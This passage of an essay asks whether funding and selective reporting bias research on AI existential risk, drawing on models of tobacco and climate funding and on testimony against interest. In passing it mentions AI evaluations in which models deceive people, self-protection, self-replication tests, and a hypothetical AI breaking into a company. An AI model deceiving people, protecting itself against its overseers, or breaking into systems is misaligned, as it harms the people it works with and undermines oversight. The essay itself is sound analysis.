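The more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the right answer. When all the researchers used the same method, the company's spending had no such effect, because the company had nothing to choose between.

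The fifth step causes much of the damage. Suppose a newcomer can learn from 20 researchers who each run 75 trials, and four of them use a method that makes the drug look better than it is. The newcomer has a 20% chance of learning that method. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the four, they run 700 of the 1,900 trials, and the chance rises to 37%, even though none of the researchers has changed their mind.

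Independent funding can make this worse. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that gave grants to anyone who ran more than 75 trials. A researcher who could run only 60 trials alone would qualify if the company paid for 20 more. The agency did better when it ignored trials that the company had funded.

This model fits AI safety in one important respect. Open Philanthropy chose Russell because he already shared its concern, and Cho suspects that its money also influences which junior researchers enter the field. If governments now give grants to the safety researchers with the most publications, they may be repeating the donors' earlier choices. But the funder in the model prefers misleading methods. If Open Philanthropy instead picked researchers whose approach was better than their colleagues', its funding would have moved the field towards the truth. The model shows that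 a field can be biased even when its researchers are sincere, but it doesn't show whether AI safety is biased.

### Sharing only the convenient results

A campaign can also mislead people with genuine research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models two tactics of the tobacco industry. In one, the industry pays for studies and publishes only those that help its case. In the other, called selective sharing, it passes on only those of other people's studies that help its case.

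In their model, scientists test a new treatment that is better than the old one. Policymakers hear from some of these scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only results that make the new treatment look worse. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and the old one works 50% of the time. In a study of ten patients, the new treatment has about a 26% chance of working for fewer than half of them. With 20 such studies, the propagandist can expect to have about five misleading results to pass on. In a study of 1,000 patients, the chance of such a result is below one in 1,000.

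In many simulations, the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better when they listened to a larger share of the scientists and when the studies were large. Adding scientists often made policymakers do worse if they still listened to the same number, because the propagandist had more flukes to choose from. Journalists who reported one result from each side also unintentionally slowed policymakers' progress toward the truth.

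Either side of the AI debate could select results this way. A campaign could publicise every test in which a model deceives someone and ignore the tests in which it behaves well, and a company could do the reverse. The UK's AI Security Institute did better when it reported that it had not found spontaneous self-replication. Readers can also protect themselves by considering that someone might have selected the results, which the policymakers in the model never do.

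Sound research can also distract people. Weatherall and colleagues note that the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, who convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work helped the industry draw attention away from cigarettes. This is close to Gebru's complaint about AI. Research on extinction could be sound and still make discrimination by today's systems look less urgent.

### Which tests carry over to AI

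| Test of the funding charge | Human-caused warming | AI existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do funders want different answers? | Yes, including an oil company and governments of different kinds | Partly, but the same experts often advise several of them |
| Are there separate lines of evidence? | Thermometers, radiocarbon, sunspot and satellite records | Theory, laboratory tests and a few incidents, each about different steps |
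| Have predictions come true? | Decades of temperature projections | Some about early steps, such as self-protection |
| Have sceptics run the tests themselves? | Berkeley Earth | No clear equivalent |

The main difference is that nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. Climate scientists also forecast conditions that no one has lived through, but they can measure the warming as it happens, and one degree is halfway to two. Progress toward an AI catastrophe has no comparable scale, so if an AI system breaks into a company, researchers can reasonably disagree about how much closer that brings extinction.

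Researchers could repeat Barnes and Bero's study with review articles on AI risk by hiding the authors' names, classifying the conclusions and then looking up who funded each article. This would show whether there is a funding effect, but not which group was mistaken, because there are no records of AI catastrophes to check the conclusions against, as there were medical records for tobacco.

We also cannot use the size of the effect in medicine to estimate its size in AI research. A drug company earns money if a trial goes well, but Moskovitz and Tuna do not sell protection from AI, although Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic. If the risk turned out to be negligible, their foundation could spend the money on global health, which it already supports, so it has some reason to want the truth. However, a philanthropist who sincerely believes a false claim may keep funding it, whereas a company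 may abandon one that stops being profitable. Holman and Bruner's mechanism applies to both kinds of funder, because it only requires that the funder prefer some approaches to others.

### Testimony against interest

Exxon's scientists are persuasive partly because their employer would have preferred a different answer. Their findings are testimony against interest, meaning statements the speaker had reason not to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oil company's scientist would report dangerous warming with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.1 if it weren't. The report would then have a likelihood ratio of 6. If the probabilities for a scientist at an environmental charity were 0.95 and 0.5, the ratio would be only 1.9.

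In AI, warnings from capabilities researchers such as Selsam count as evidence, because these researchers would lose work they value if people listened. Hinton's warning counts to some degree, since it cast doubt on the value of his life's work. Warnings from company executives are harder to classify, because alarm might win them investors or favourable rules. China's safety frameworks count a little, since the Chinese government also has reasons to dismiss the risk.

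Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the source's usual position. Bengio's 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes that no current system could cause loss of control, and that conclusion deserves more weight than the same statement from Nvidia. Likewise, a warning of extinction from LeCun would be worth more than another from Bengio.

Even the best of this testimony is weaker than that of Exxon's scientists. The warnings from Selsam and Hinton are good evidence that they are sincere, but those scientists also made numerical forecasts that others could check, and the forecasts were mostly right.

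Exxon's scientists also wrote some of their forecasts for managers rather than the public. Private risk assessments from AI companies would be similarly valuable. If a company ridiculed the danger in public but its staff took it seriously in internal memos, those memos would be some of the best testimony available. It would be strong evidence of hype if staff at a company that warns of extinction called the risk negligible in theirs.
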